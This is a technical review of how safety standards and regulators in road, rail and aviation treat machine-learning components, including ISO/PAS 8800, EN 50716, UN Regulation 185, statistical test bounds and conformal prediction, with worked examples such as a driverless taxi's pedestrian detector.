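ISO 26262 covers faults, including both hardware failures and design mistakes. Engineers score each hazard for severity (S1 to S3), how often the situation occurs (exposure, E1 to E4) and how easily people could avoid the harm (controllability, C1 to C3). The scores determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. A common shortcut is to add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

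A missed pedestrian scores 10 for the taxi because the collision could kill (S3), the taxi meets pedestrians on almost every trip (E4), and it has no driver to brake (C3). The same miss by an emergency-braking assistant in a car with a driver might score only 8, because most drivers would brake anyway (C1).

The ASIL then determines which methods the developers should use. According to *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024), the software part of ISO 26262 marks highly recommended practices with "++", recommended ones with "+" and those with no recommendation with "o". ISO 26262 derives from IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic systems. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) notes that under this family of standards an independent body checks whether the developers have met the requirements.

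ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has failed. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as the umbrella or a low sun, that make a working system behave dangerously. They reduce the known dangers by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive, and they use simulation and road tests to search for dangers nobody has thought of. Most of a trained network's dangerous errors probably fall under this standard, because a network that misclassifies a pedestrian is still calculating the formula its developers installed.

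*Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is ISO's specification for AI in vehicles. It adapts ISO 26262 to faults in AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to their insufficient performance. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. It leaves the hazard analysis to the older standards, so the people who apply it start from the taxi's ASIL D.

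ISO/PAS 8800 contains few detailed requirements. ISO explains that applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for one document to set out what every product must achieve. The document mainly covers how to build a safety argument for a particular project. Two carmakers could therefore both follow it and settle on different acceptable error rates, and much depends on how critically the assessor reads their arguments. The document is likely to change, since ISO already lists it as "to be revised".

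### Following one requirement through ISO/PAS 8800

Suppose the taxi must not hit a pedestrian in its path on a city street with a 50 km/h speed limit. The figures that follow are illustrative, since each project sets its own.

Engineers first turn this into safety requirements for the AI system. At 50 km/h, the taxi travels 13.9 metres a second. On a wet road where it can slow by 4 metres per second each second, it needs 24 metres to brake, plus 7 metres for a half-second delay before the brakes act. It must therefore detect the pedestrian at least 31 metres away. If the camera gets a clear view at 40 metres and takes ten images a second, the network has 9 metres, or about 0.65 seconds and six images, to find the pedestrian.

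The engineers could first require the network to report every pedestrian in the path in at least two of those six images. Requiring two makes a shadow in a single image less likely to trigger the brakes. The engineers then define "pedestrian" more closely, to include children, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles, and set limits on misses and false alarms. ISO treats the choice of metrics as part of this step. The usual metric, the share of pedestrians found across all images, would be a poor choice here because a network could score well on it and still miss one child in all six images.

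Some dangers need a requirement on a part of the car other than the detector. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, the taxi would be too close to stop even with a perfect detector. The software that sets its speed must therefore make it drive more slowly past parked vehicles.

The engineers next turn to the data. ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a life cycle for each data set, from safety analysis and requirements through design and collection to verification, validation and maintenance. In the safety analysis, the engineers look for ways the data could cause the network to miss a pedestrian. Labellers might, for example, have skipped people half hidden by parked cars, which would train the network to ignore them. The engineers could then require a minimum number of half-hidden pedestrians at each distance and have two people label every image. Verification checks that the data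 set meets these requirements, and validation checks that the requirements were right for the streets where the taxi will work.

The engineers also choose the type of model and the architecture around it. They might add a radar so that the taxi does not depend on the camera alone. ISO 26262 lets engineers split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, each of which then needs only ASIL B. EASA does not allow this kind of reduction inside a learned constituent. Independence would be hard to show for two networks, because networks trained on similar images may well miss the same pedestrian.

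Verification starts with tests of the network alone, then of the complete AI system and the car. Testing with real children in a car's path would be too dangerous, so engineers use dummies on a test track and simulated pedestrians. They must also check that the network responds to simulated pedestrians much as it does to real ones. When a test fails, a safety analysis traces the error to its cause. If the network misses a person with an umbrella at dusk, the training data may contain too few umbrellas, or the camera may perform poorly in low light, a problem that more training would not fix.

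The results go into the assurance argument, which is the AI system's part of the safety case. Its top claim might be that the AI system meets its pedestrian requirement throughout the taxi's operational design domain (ODD). The argument needs both numbers and reasoning. If the system misses one pedestrian in 100,000 test encounters, the developers still have to explain why those encounters are a fair sample of those in the city. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers the software tools used to train the model, because an error in a tool could affect every network trained with it.

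After release, the operator collects data from the fleet, assesses any new risk and re-evaluates the assurance argument. If the taxis detect riders of a new kind of electric scooter too late, the operator can lower the taxis' speed immediately while engineers retrain the network. The retrained network then needs validation and approval again, because training that improves detection of scooter riders can make detection of other people worse.

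### Type approval and self-certification

None of these three ISO documents is law. Carmakers often write ISO 26262 into their contracts with suppliers, but each country's law determines whether a car can be sold there.

In Europe and many other places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. A technical service tests sample vehicles and examines documents, and the authority then grants type approval. Countries that apply the same United Nations vehicle regulation recognise each other's approvals under it. The EU has its own regulation on fully automated vehicles, (EU) 2022/1426, which originally allowed approval only in small series.

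On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the text of a regulation on automated driving systems in road vehicles, including cars, buses and goods vehicles. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes it as part of the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026), manufacturers must have a safety management system and use a safety case to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. An authority would examine the driving system as a whole, so the taxi's pedestrian network would not get a separate approval.

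After the forum's vote, the countries in the agreement can still block the regulation. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave them six months to object to "draft" Regulation No. 185. It becomes binding unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027, but it will not bind any country that objected. Many older regulations also need to change because they assume that a vehicle has a driver. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle regulation, counted 92 proposed amendments to 88 regulations by June. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the new rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but warned against treating them as definitive proof that the technology works.

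The United States uses self-certification instead. The manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve them before sale. The agency can test vehicles later, investigate defects and order recalls. Some states, such as California, require a permit for driverless vehicles on their roads.

The United States is not a party to the agreement behind Regulation No. 185. It belongs to another UN agreement, for which the forum prepared a parallel global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the proposal's main duties: a safety management system, a safety case, tests (in simulation, on tracks and on roads), and monitoring after release. Each country must implement these duties through its own rulemaking, as the law firm Sidley (2026) explains, so they do not automatically bind American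 manufacturers.

Under type approval, an authority must find the taxi's assurance argument convincing before passengers get in. The federal government leaves that judgement to the manufacturer under self-certification, and the manufacturer faces recalls and lawsuits if it is wrong.

### What EN 50716 recommends

The European standard for railway software is EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023). CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, wrote it to replace separate standards for signalling and on-board software. An annex grades each development technique for every SIL and for "basic integrity", the grade below SIL 1. The grades are mandatory (M), highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), no recommendation (–) and not recommended (NR). Three of the entries are:

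| Technique | Basic integrity | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive programming (the program checks for abnormal data) | – | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Traceability (links from requirements to design, code and tests) | R | HR | HR | M | M |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | – | NR | NR | NR | NR |

A supplier may use a technique that the standard marks "not recommended", but must explain its reasons in the software quality assurance plan or a related document. Using one also carries a commercial risk, because a supplier that departs from the standard's approved combinations of techniques has to persuade the assessor, who may refuse. If a supplier uses one of those combinations, the assessor must accept that selection and check only that the supplier applied the techniques correctly.

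CENELEC gives four reasons for its caution. Training data can be incomplete, and test coverage is difficult to measure. The model also approximates its task statistically, so it may have learned the wrong function. Finally, it learns correlations rather than causes, so a small change to an image can completely change the result.

The standard describes these problems as hard, meaning that neither existing techniques nor those in development can be relied on to solve them. Because of these problems, trained networks would still not be acceptable at SIL 3 and 4 even if the "NR" were removed from the table. Traceability is mandatory at those levels, and a supplier cannot trace a requirement to particular weights.

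EN 50716 is more restrictive than its parent standard, IEC 61508. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against AI only above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices. The difference is small in practice because the reasons for doubting a trained network's reliability are the same under both standards.

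In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment, A1, to its standard *Railway Applications*, for comment until 26 June. The draft adds no technical requirements. It mainly clarifies how the standard applies to engineers who use AI as a tool. The table that contains the "NR" entry covers the architecture of software that runs on the railway, and the draft states that the table does not apply directly to support tools or to the production of source code. An engineer could therefore use a language model to propose test cases for a braking program without having to justify a technique that the standard does not recommend.

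The draft would keep the standard's existing rules for tools and add advice on a problem particular to AI tools. The supplier of a cloud-based model may change it without notice, so a railway company might be unable to reproduce the model's results years later. The draft advises users to record the version of the model and its data, and to consider keeping a local copy.

The amendment would leave the "NR" entries and the four problems in place, so it would not help the maker of an obstacle detector. CENELEC says it is difficult to relax the recommendation now because there are no mature and widely accepted standards for verifying machine learning in safety-critical systems.

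### What the French safety authority wants to see

EN 50716 is voluntary, although complying with a standard that the EU has officially cited creates a presumption that a product meets the corresponding legal requirements. A public authority decides whether to authorise a train. France's authority, EPSF, set out its tentative position in *Artificial intelligence* (2023). An internal working group drafted the note as a first set of thoughts, and EPSF says it has no expertise in machine learning. The note is still useful to applicants because few railway authorities have described in such detail what they would want to see.

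EPSF would not authorise a learned component separately. It would authorise the whole train, or a whole installation beside the track, and the component's evidence would form part of that safety demonstration. The note sets four requirements:

1. The applicant must demonstrate an accuracy level for each of the component's outputs, within a stated scope of use.
2. A monitoring process must check that this accuracy lasts.
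3. After an accident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the component did.
4. The people who use or investigate the component must have the skills and tools to judge its outputs critically.

The phrase "each of the component's outputs" matters because some errors are more dangerous than others. EPSF describes a camera that reports either "no obstacle" or one of five things: a person, an animal, a tree, a rock or smoke. The train brakes for the first four, so mistaking a person for a rock does no harm. For smoke, the train speeds up to the maximum permitted speed, because a fire beside the line could spread to a stationary train. Mistaking a person for smoke could therefore be fatal. An overall accuracy of 99% would not distinguish between these errors, so the safety demonstration needs separate figures for "no obstacle" and for "smoke".

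EPSF wants monitoring because the inputs can drift. Even a new windscreen with a different tint could alter every image. EPSF also expects the developer to stop all learning before the train enters service and to record the inputs on a robust "black box", so that investigators could run the same images through the same model after an accident.

In a later conference paper, *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, Boucault, Bahloul and other EPSF staff kept the four requirements but were more definite about the kind of evidence. They considered a formal proof of accuracy difficult with current methods and assumed that the safety demonstration would be partly statistical, but left open how many tests would be enough. They also explained why driverless metros, which have run since the 1980s, are not a sufficient precedent for autonomous main-line trains. Metro lines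 have special equipment for communication between train and track, whereas autonomous main-line trains are meant to run on existing lines and read the signals themselves.

The safety demonstration must also guarantee that nobody uses the system outside its scope of use, which EPSF defines by limits such as speed, daylight and weather. The German specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004 calls this scope the ODD and covers it in more detail. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that the specification gives ten purposes for an ODD and sets out the steps for managing one throughout its life. One purpose is to identify the sensors or data the train needs to detect that it has left its ODD. For example, a train that must stay out of thick fog needs a way to measure visibility.

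*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) discusses a proposal to divide the operational design domain (ODD) into many "micro-ODDs", such as an adult on a straight track in light rain. Each would have its own requirement, training images and tests, which assessors could use to trace the general requirement to the network. Engineers would still have to show that the micro-ODDs together cover the railway.

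### Where railways use AI now

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at Alstom state that railways apply AI only to functions that are not safety-critical, and other sources largely support this. In 2023, CENELEC observed that industries used AI components in products only where rigorous software verification was not required. The 2026 draft amendment omits this observation, perhaps because it is no longer true of other industries, but mentions no safety-critical use on railways. Thomas and Conrad describe obstacle detection for main-line trains as a subject of research projects, and find railways behind the car and aviation industries in setting rules for it.

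However, the statement depends on what counts as AI. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues themselves cite a 1991 expert system for railway interlocking. Many people would call such a system AI, and it applies rules that people can read and check. The statement is easier to defend if it covers only trained models.

It also depends on what counts as safety-critical. One of EPSF's examples is a system that analyses rails for cracks and suggests repairs. Although a maintenance worker makes the decision, the system can still contribute to an accident. If it misses a crack, the worker receives no warning, and the rail may break and derail a train. If a railway reduces its manual inspections because it trusts the system, the system becomes more critical, even if its classification stays the same.

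How far trained models are from being used in safety functions depends on the target they would have to meet. EU Regulation No 402/2013 on railway risk assessment allows an applicant to rely on accepted rules, on a similar system already in use, or on an explicit estimate of the risk. An explicit estimate is usually the only choice for machine learning, because there are no accepted rules for it yet and metros are not similar enough to serve as the comparison. For a failure that could directly cause a catastrophic accident, the regulation normally sets an objective of 10⁻⁹ per hour. An applicant can use a less strict objective by showing that it maintains the country's existing level of safety.

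This exception could matter a great deal for obstacle detection, because drivers are not very good at it. A train often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see. Thomas and Conrad cite a 2024 study that found drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. If authorities accept drivers as the standard, a detector with a modest miss rate might maintain the existing level of safety. However, drivers' performance is hard to measure, and the public may be less forgiving of a machine that misses a person a driver would have seen.

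Published proposals for such targets range from SIL 1 to SIL 3. The German research project safe.trAIn allows the detection system to fail on 1% of the occasions when it is needed. If a dangerous obstacle appears once in 10,000 hours, as in the earlier train camera example, this corresponds to SIL 1. Thomas and Conrad expect that a learned component alone could reach basic integrity, or possibly an initial SIL. For anything higher, they would combine it with other measures, such as a conventional component that checks its results.

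### A shared base for both sectors

Standards bodies are also working on cross-sector guidance. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI and functional safety. Standards Australia's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition of that report, lists three situations: AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. For trains, these could be an obstacle detector, a conventional speed limiter on an AI-controlled train, and a program that suggests test cases.

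The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III nobody has yet identified adequate ones. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might be in Class I, but a large image network would not. ISO adapted much of this framework to cars in ISO/PAS 8800 but did not use the classes explicitly.

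TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. Its more detailed successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will be a technical specification, which can contain requirements. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe it as still under development. It could help railways most, because CENELEC gives the lack of accepted standards of this kind as its reason for not relaxing EN 50716.

### The four sectors compared

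The table below compares the position in aviation, space, road and rail. The integrity levels in the last column belong to different scales, so ASIL D is not simply a higher grade than DAL C. Where a document sets no fixed limit, it leaves the decision to the people who judge the evidence. This does not mean that anyone has assured a learned component at the highest level.

| Sector | Main documents | Binding? | Who decides | Highest level open to a learned component |
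|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02; ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | No, but EASA can apply its guidance to a particular project | EASA or the FAA | DAL C under EASA's guidance |
| Spacecraft (ESA projects) | ECSS software standards and machine learning handbook | The standards bind through contracts; the handbook is advice | The customer | No fixed limit |
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | No, but vehicle approval and safety laws are | An authority under type approval; the manufacturer in the United States | No fixed limit, so ASIL D in principle |
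| Trains (Europe) | EN 50716 | No, but EU law on risk assessment is | A national safety authority or the EU Agency for Railways | Basic integrity; SIL 1 to 4 only with a written justification |

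## Evidence from data sets and statistical tests

A test set is a sample of the situations a learned component will meet in service. If a network detects 9,900 of 10,000 test obstacles, its miss rate in service is probably close to 1%, provided that the test obstacles and conditions resemble those in service. Engineers can calculate the margin of error and compare the result with the limit from the hazard analysis. But the strictest limits require far more data than anyone can collect, and most of the calculations also assume that the tests are independent.

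### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose a component passes n independent tests without a failure. Its probability of failure, p, could still be above zero. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

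p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the component fails in fewer than three tests per 1,000. If the true failure rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 campaigns of 1,000 tests would end without a failure.

The same rule applies to hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate:

| Failure rate to show | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system running continuously |
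|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per hour | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

A single failure during testing raises the last figure to about 4.7 billion hours. Strictly speaking, retraining the network also restarts the count, because the new weights make it a different component.

Testing is more practical when engineers can create the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it. In the earlier train example, an obstacle appeared once in 10,000 hours, and SIL 4 required the detector to miss fewer than one obstacle in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 test obstacles without a miss would support that miss rate. The engineers would still need separate evidence that obstacles are as rare as they assumed. The tests would also have to differ substantially from one another, so 30,000 pictures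 of the same dummy on the same track would not be enough.

### From images to hours

A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a network with 99% accuracy gets 360 images wrong every hour. The network would need an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image to get only one image wrong in a billion hours. Confirming that rate would take around 100 trillion test images.

This comparison is too harsh, because a brief error is usually harmless. The 360 errors might be scattered through the hour, but they might also occur consecutively over 36 seconds, during which a train at 80 km/h travels 800 metres.

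Errors tend to come in runs because consecutive images are nearly identical. A network that misses a child in one image will probably miss the child in the next. Ten thousand images from one approach to an obstacle are therefore closer to one test than to ten thousand, and engineers who count each image as a separate test overestimate how much evidence they have.

Tracking an object over several images makes isolated errors harmless, but it helps much less with runs of errors. The driverless taxi in the earlier example had to detect a pedestrian in at least two of six images. If the network missed 1% of images independently, the chance of failing would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If it had the same miss rate but always missed either all six images or none, the chance would be 1%, which is 17 million times higher. Engineers have to test whole encounters, and count each one as a single test, to find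 out where a real network lies between these extremes.

### An aircraft emergency braking system

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, used a system's safety target to work out how well its network must perform. The example is a camera used to detect "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. If the aircraft approaches a restricted area, the system warns the pilots. It can also brake automatically, but Pai considered only the warning.

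The pilots also look for the signs, so the hazard analysis rates a failure of the warning as "minor" and allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, which shows how component failures combine into a system failure, allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the detector misses. An aircraft passes two signs per flight on average, which halves the limit to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The time available for detection limits how many images the network gets. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres a second, and the camera must detect a sign from up to 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking. This leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, and the system uses 12 images in that time.

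Pai's design confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, so it takes seven misses to lose a sign. If q is the chance of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent, the chance of losing the sign is

P = Σ (i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. P reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when q is about 0.124. Pai set the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings P down to 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten, which sounds poor for a safety function, could therefore be good enough.

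The result is sensitive to these choices. An earlier assessment of the same system, which Pai adapted, allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image and required only five detections. With those values, Pai's formula gives a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

The main weakness is the assumption of independence. Pai acknowledges that video images are not independent but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements, as long as engineers verify the system with realistic sequences. Pai also argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and the worst case, so a network that meets the requirements will meet the safety target.

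That second argument is not convincing for the requirement on single images. A network could meet the 10% limit per image and still miss every image of one sign in ten, which is 500 times the rate of missed signs that the safety target allows. The requirement on whole signs therefore needs its own test. By the 3/n rule, this test requires 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure. An airport vehicle with a camera could perhaps record these, if the engineers varied the airports, weather and light enough.

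Pai's requirements are also incomplete. They assume that the camera works and that no other objects resemble the sign. Pai says they will be too optimistic until they cover false alarms and misclassifications.

### Generalisation bounds

Engineers also need to know how many images they must test to check a miss rate of 10%. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages:

P(|R − R_test| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

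R is the true error rate in service, R_test is the error rate measured on n test images, and ε is the largest difference between them that the engineers will tolerate. Pai set ε to 0.012, half the gap between the requirement of 0.1 and the limit of 0.124, and accepted a one in 1,000 chance of a larger difference. With these values, the test requires 26,393 independent images.

The inequality holds for any pattern of errors, but this generality makes it pessimistic. A common approximation based on the normal distribution would require only about 6,800 images for the same tolerance. Halving ε quadruples the number of images required, so the inequality is poorly suited to rare failures. Under the inequality, measuring a miss rate to within one in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes 184 million images. Under the 3/n rule, 30,000 tests without a miss are enough to show that the rate is below one in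 10,000.

A bound calculated from the training data is far looser still. A test bound has to cover only one model, because the engineers fix the model before they use the test images. Training searches a vast family of possible models for one that fits the training images, and some will fit by luck, so a training bound must cover every model that the search could have chosen. With M possible models and N training images, the right side of the inequality becomes 2M · e^(−2Nε²).

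A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. To keep ε at 0.01, the engineers would need about 110 billion training images, similar to the number from the formula in EASA's guidance. Training would never reach most of those settings, so the real gap is usually much smaller than the bound. Some tighter bounds account for the training method or for how far a network can be compressed.

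EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to test such methods on aviation problems. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out over two years. Their three cases were:

- software that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, with a target of 10% of words wrong
- a system that finds dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy
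- a small network that replaces the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones

*MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024) reported that the generalisation bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. It also warned that some bounds based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who used such a bound to choose between networks could pick the worse network. Image detectors generally use deep networks, so their developers will have to rely mostly on test data.

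Even a tight bound limits only the average error. A train's obstacle detector that misses 1% of obstacles on average may miss 20% in snow. EASA tells applicants to allow for this variation when they use a bound in a safety assessment.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a range to each output, with a guaranteed probability that the range contains the right answer. Galibert and colleagues list it among the methods that can supplement generalisation bounds, which apply to the average error and do not show which individual outputs to distrust.

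Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle, and the engineers want ranges that contain the true distance 90% of the time. To calibrate the ranges, they take 19 images that were not used in training and whose true distances are known, and record the network's error on each. They then sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 18th, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th error is 12 metres, they add 12 metres on each side of every future estimate, so an estimate of 300 metres becomes a range of 288 to 312 metres.

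In general, with n calibration images and an accepted failure probability α, the engineers take the error in position k, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

If the new image comes from the same source as the 19 calibration images, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 20. The chance that it is among the 18 smallest is therefore 18/20, or 90%. This holds regardless of how the network works or how good it is. However, a bad network gets wide ranges, and if they are wide enough, the train would have to brake for almost anything.

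The guarantee has three limits that matter for safety. First, like a generalisation bound, it applies on average. If a tenth of journeys are at night, ranges that are right 99% of the time by day but only 9% at night still achieve 90% overall. Engineers can calibrate separately for night if they have enough night images.

Strong guarantees also need a lot of data. A range that fails at most once in 10,000 times requires at least 9,999 calibration images, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. A range around a distance does not help if the network never detects the obstacle. To address missed detections, engineers would have to apply the method to detection, for example by calibrating the score above which the system reports an obstacle.

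### Complete and representative data

All the methods described so far depend on how well the data match the operational design domain (ODD). In its slides on the MLEAP project, EASA calls the balance between representativeness (realistic proportions) and diversity delicate, and a simple calculation shows why.

Suppose snow accounts for 1% of a railway's running hours. A representative test set of 10,000 obstacles contains only 100 in snow. If the detector finds all 100, the 3/n rule shows only that its miss rate in snow is below 3%. If it misses 20 of the 100 and none of the obstacles outside snow, its overall miss rate is just 0.2%, so the problem is easy to overlook.

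The engineers can instead test 3,000 obstacles in snow and correct for the extra snow afterwards. They measure the error rate eₖ in each condition k and weight it by wₖ, that condition's share of real operation:

overall error = Σ wₖ · eₖ

The weight given to each condition needs evidence too, such as weather records for the line. This method also allows a separate limit for each condition, which would stop good results in clear weather from offsetting bad ones in snow.

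Engineers can use standard statistical tests, such as the chi-square test, to compare the brightness or time of day in a data set with the expected distribution. Conditions that nobody can reduce to a number are much harder to check. For example, two sets of images can match in brightness, season and weather and still have different backgrounds. EASA suggests several methods for such data. One compresses each image into two or three numbers and plots them, so that an empty area on the plot may indicate missing data. Another uses a separate model to estimate how likely a data set is to have come from the intended domain. Engineers can test that model without labelling any images, but they must show that it accepts suitable data sets and rejects unsuitable ones.

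Galibert and colleagues reviewed more than 80 publications and tools for judging completeness and representativeness, and identified more than 15 factors that influence them. They tried the most promising methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on the aviation cases. The methods gave some useful results for tables and images, but not for speech. None could isolate the effect of even a few factors, and experts had to interpret all the results carefully. The project concluded that no single method was enough. An assessor therefore has no agreed score to check and has to judge the experts' reasoning.

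The project recommends that developers use the ODD to decide what data to collect, then use the trained model's errors to find gaps in the data. They should also examine how the remaining errors are distributed. For the damage detector, 95% accuracy would be more worrying if the 5% it got wrong were all dents in the same part of the fuselage. The project also advises choosing measures that reflect what the system is for, splitting the data properly, and combining statistical tests with simulation.

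Good data can become outdated when operating conditions change. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of obstacles in clear weather and 5% in snow. If snow accounts for 1% of running hours, the overall miss rate is about 0.15%. In a hard winter with 20% snow, it rises to nearly 1.1%, about seven times as high, although the network has not changed.

A generalisation bound calculated from the earlier data no longer applies in that winter, and conformal ranges may contain the true value less often than stated. If the engineers know the new proportions and have tested enough obstacles in snow, they can recalculate both. They cannot do this for objects missing from their data, such as a new kind of trackside vehicle. EASA advises aviation authorities to ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift after deployment.

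### A pipeline for metal fatigue

Some industrial applications work with far fewer numbers than image detectors do, which makes them easier to test. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues, 2025) uses machine learning to predict how many flights a part of a wing can make before a detectable crack starts. The team came from Airbus Defence and Space, the Technical University of Madrid and a Spanish physics institute. Their data cover 38 locations on the wing of a military aircraft.

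Engineers normally simulate the air loads and the resulting stresses for each part of a flight, count the stress cycles and calculate the damage. The simulations take a lot of time and computing power. The team first tried to replace the whole calculation with one network, but it learned poorly and was hard to interpret. They then divided it into three stages:

1. **Stress.** The inputs describe each segment of a flight, such as climb or cruise, with up to 12 values, including speed, altitude and flap position. One network predicts four stress values for the segments in the air. On the ground, a simple formula for each wing location predicts the stress from the fuel weight.
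2. **Damage.** Two networks predict the average damage per flight. One covers the large stress cycle that occurs once per flight, between the ground and the air, and the other covers the smaller cycles from gusts and manoeuvres.
3. **Life.** A final model predicts the number of flights until a crack starts.

The division into stages helps with assurance because engineers can compare each stage with the corresponding step of the conventional calculation. The validation covers the statistical behaviour of the errors as well as their average size, using tools such as 95% confidence intervals and tests that compare distributions. Ladrón and colleagues report accurate predictions and a thorough description of the predictions' uncertainty.

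Validation has to cover the final prediction as well as each stage, because errors can grow from one stage to the next. For example, if fatigue life falls with the fifth power of stress, a stress estimate that is 5% too low makes the predicted life 29% too long. Validation also has to report overestimates and underestimates of life separately, because an overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate, which only leads to an early inspection.

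The reference values in the study came from the conventional calculation, which uses a simplified rule for adding up damage, not from cracks in real wings. Good agreement with these values shows that the pipeline reproduces that calculation, including any errors in it. This may be enough, since the team presents the pipeline as a way to complement conventional methods and run fewer simulations. The word "certifiable" in the title is the team's own assessment. Each of the 38 wing locations has its own formula for stress on the ground, so engineers would need new data to add another location.

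### Can testing reach the highest levels?

A common objection to statistical evidence is that it can never support the strictest safety targets. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, which is out of reach, and the true requirement is probably higher because real tests are never fully independent. Generalisation bounds and conformal ranges do not avoid the problem, because they also need more data as the target becomes stricter. Conventional software relies on rigorous development instead of such measurements, but rigorous development is not enough for a learned component.

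The usual reply is that the whole system has to meet the target, and good design can greatly reduce what the network must achieve. In the braking system, for example, the warning is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours because the pilots remain the main protection, and the network is allowed to miss one image in ten because the system combines 12 images. Engineers can test both figures with a realistic amount of data.

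The reply is sound only if the parts of the system fail independently. In Pai's formula, a miss rate of about 2% per image, which looks easy to achieve, would meet even a limit of 10⁻⁹ per sign, but this result comes almost entirely from assuming that the 12 images are independent. Confirming directly that the system meets that limit would take 3 billion approaches without a failure. A pilot looking out of the window is a more independent check than another image from the same camera, although thick fog could hide the sign from both the pilot and the camera.

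## Evidence of robustness, from stress tests to mathematical proof

Engineers need evidence that a learned component still works when fog, a dirty lens or a failing sensor changes the images it receives. They can disturb the test images and measure the results. For some components, they can also prove mathematically that no disturbance within a stated range changes the output. Such a proof covers every input in the range, which testing cannot do. However, engineers can only prove properties they can write as formulas, and the calculations quickly become too long as networks grow.

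### Two meanings of robustness

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust. As Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, point out, it does not specify clearly what this means or how to assess it, and leaves the details to technical standards. ISO/IEC 24029, the international series on the robustness of neural networks, and EASA's guidance for aviation use these definitions:

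| Document | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Robustness | The system keeps its level of performance "under any circumstances" |
| ISO/IEC 24029 (draft Part 3) | Stability | The output does not vary under specified disturbances of the input |
| EASA's Issue 02 | Robustness | The system keeps its level of performance under all foreseeable conditions |
| EASA's Issue 02 | Stability of the model | A small change in the input causes only a small change in the output |

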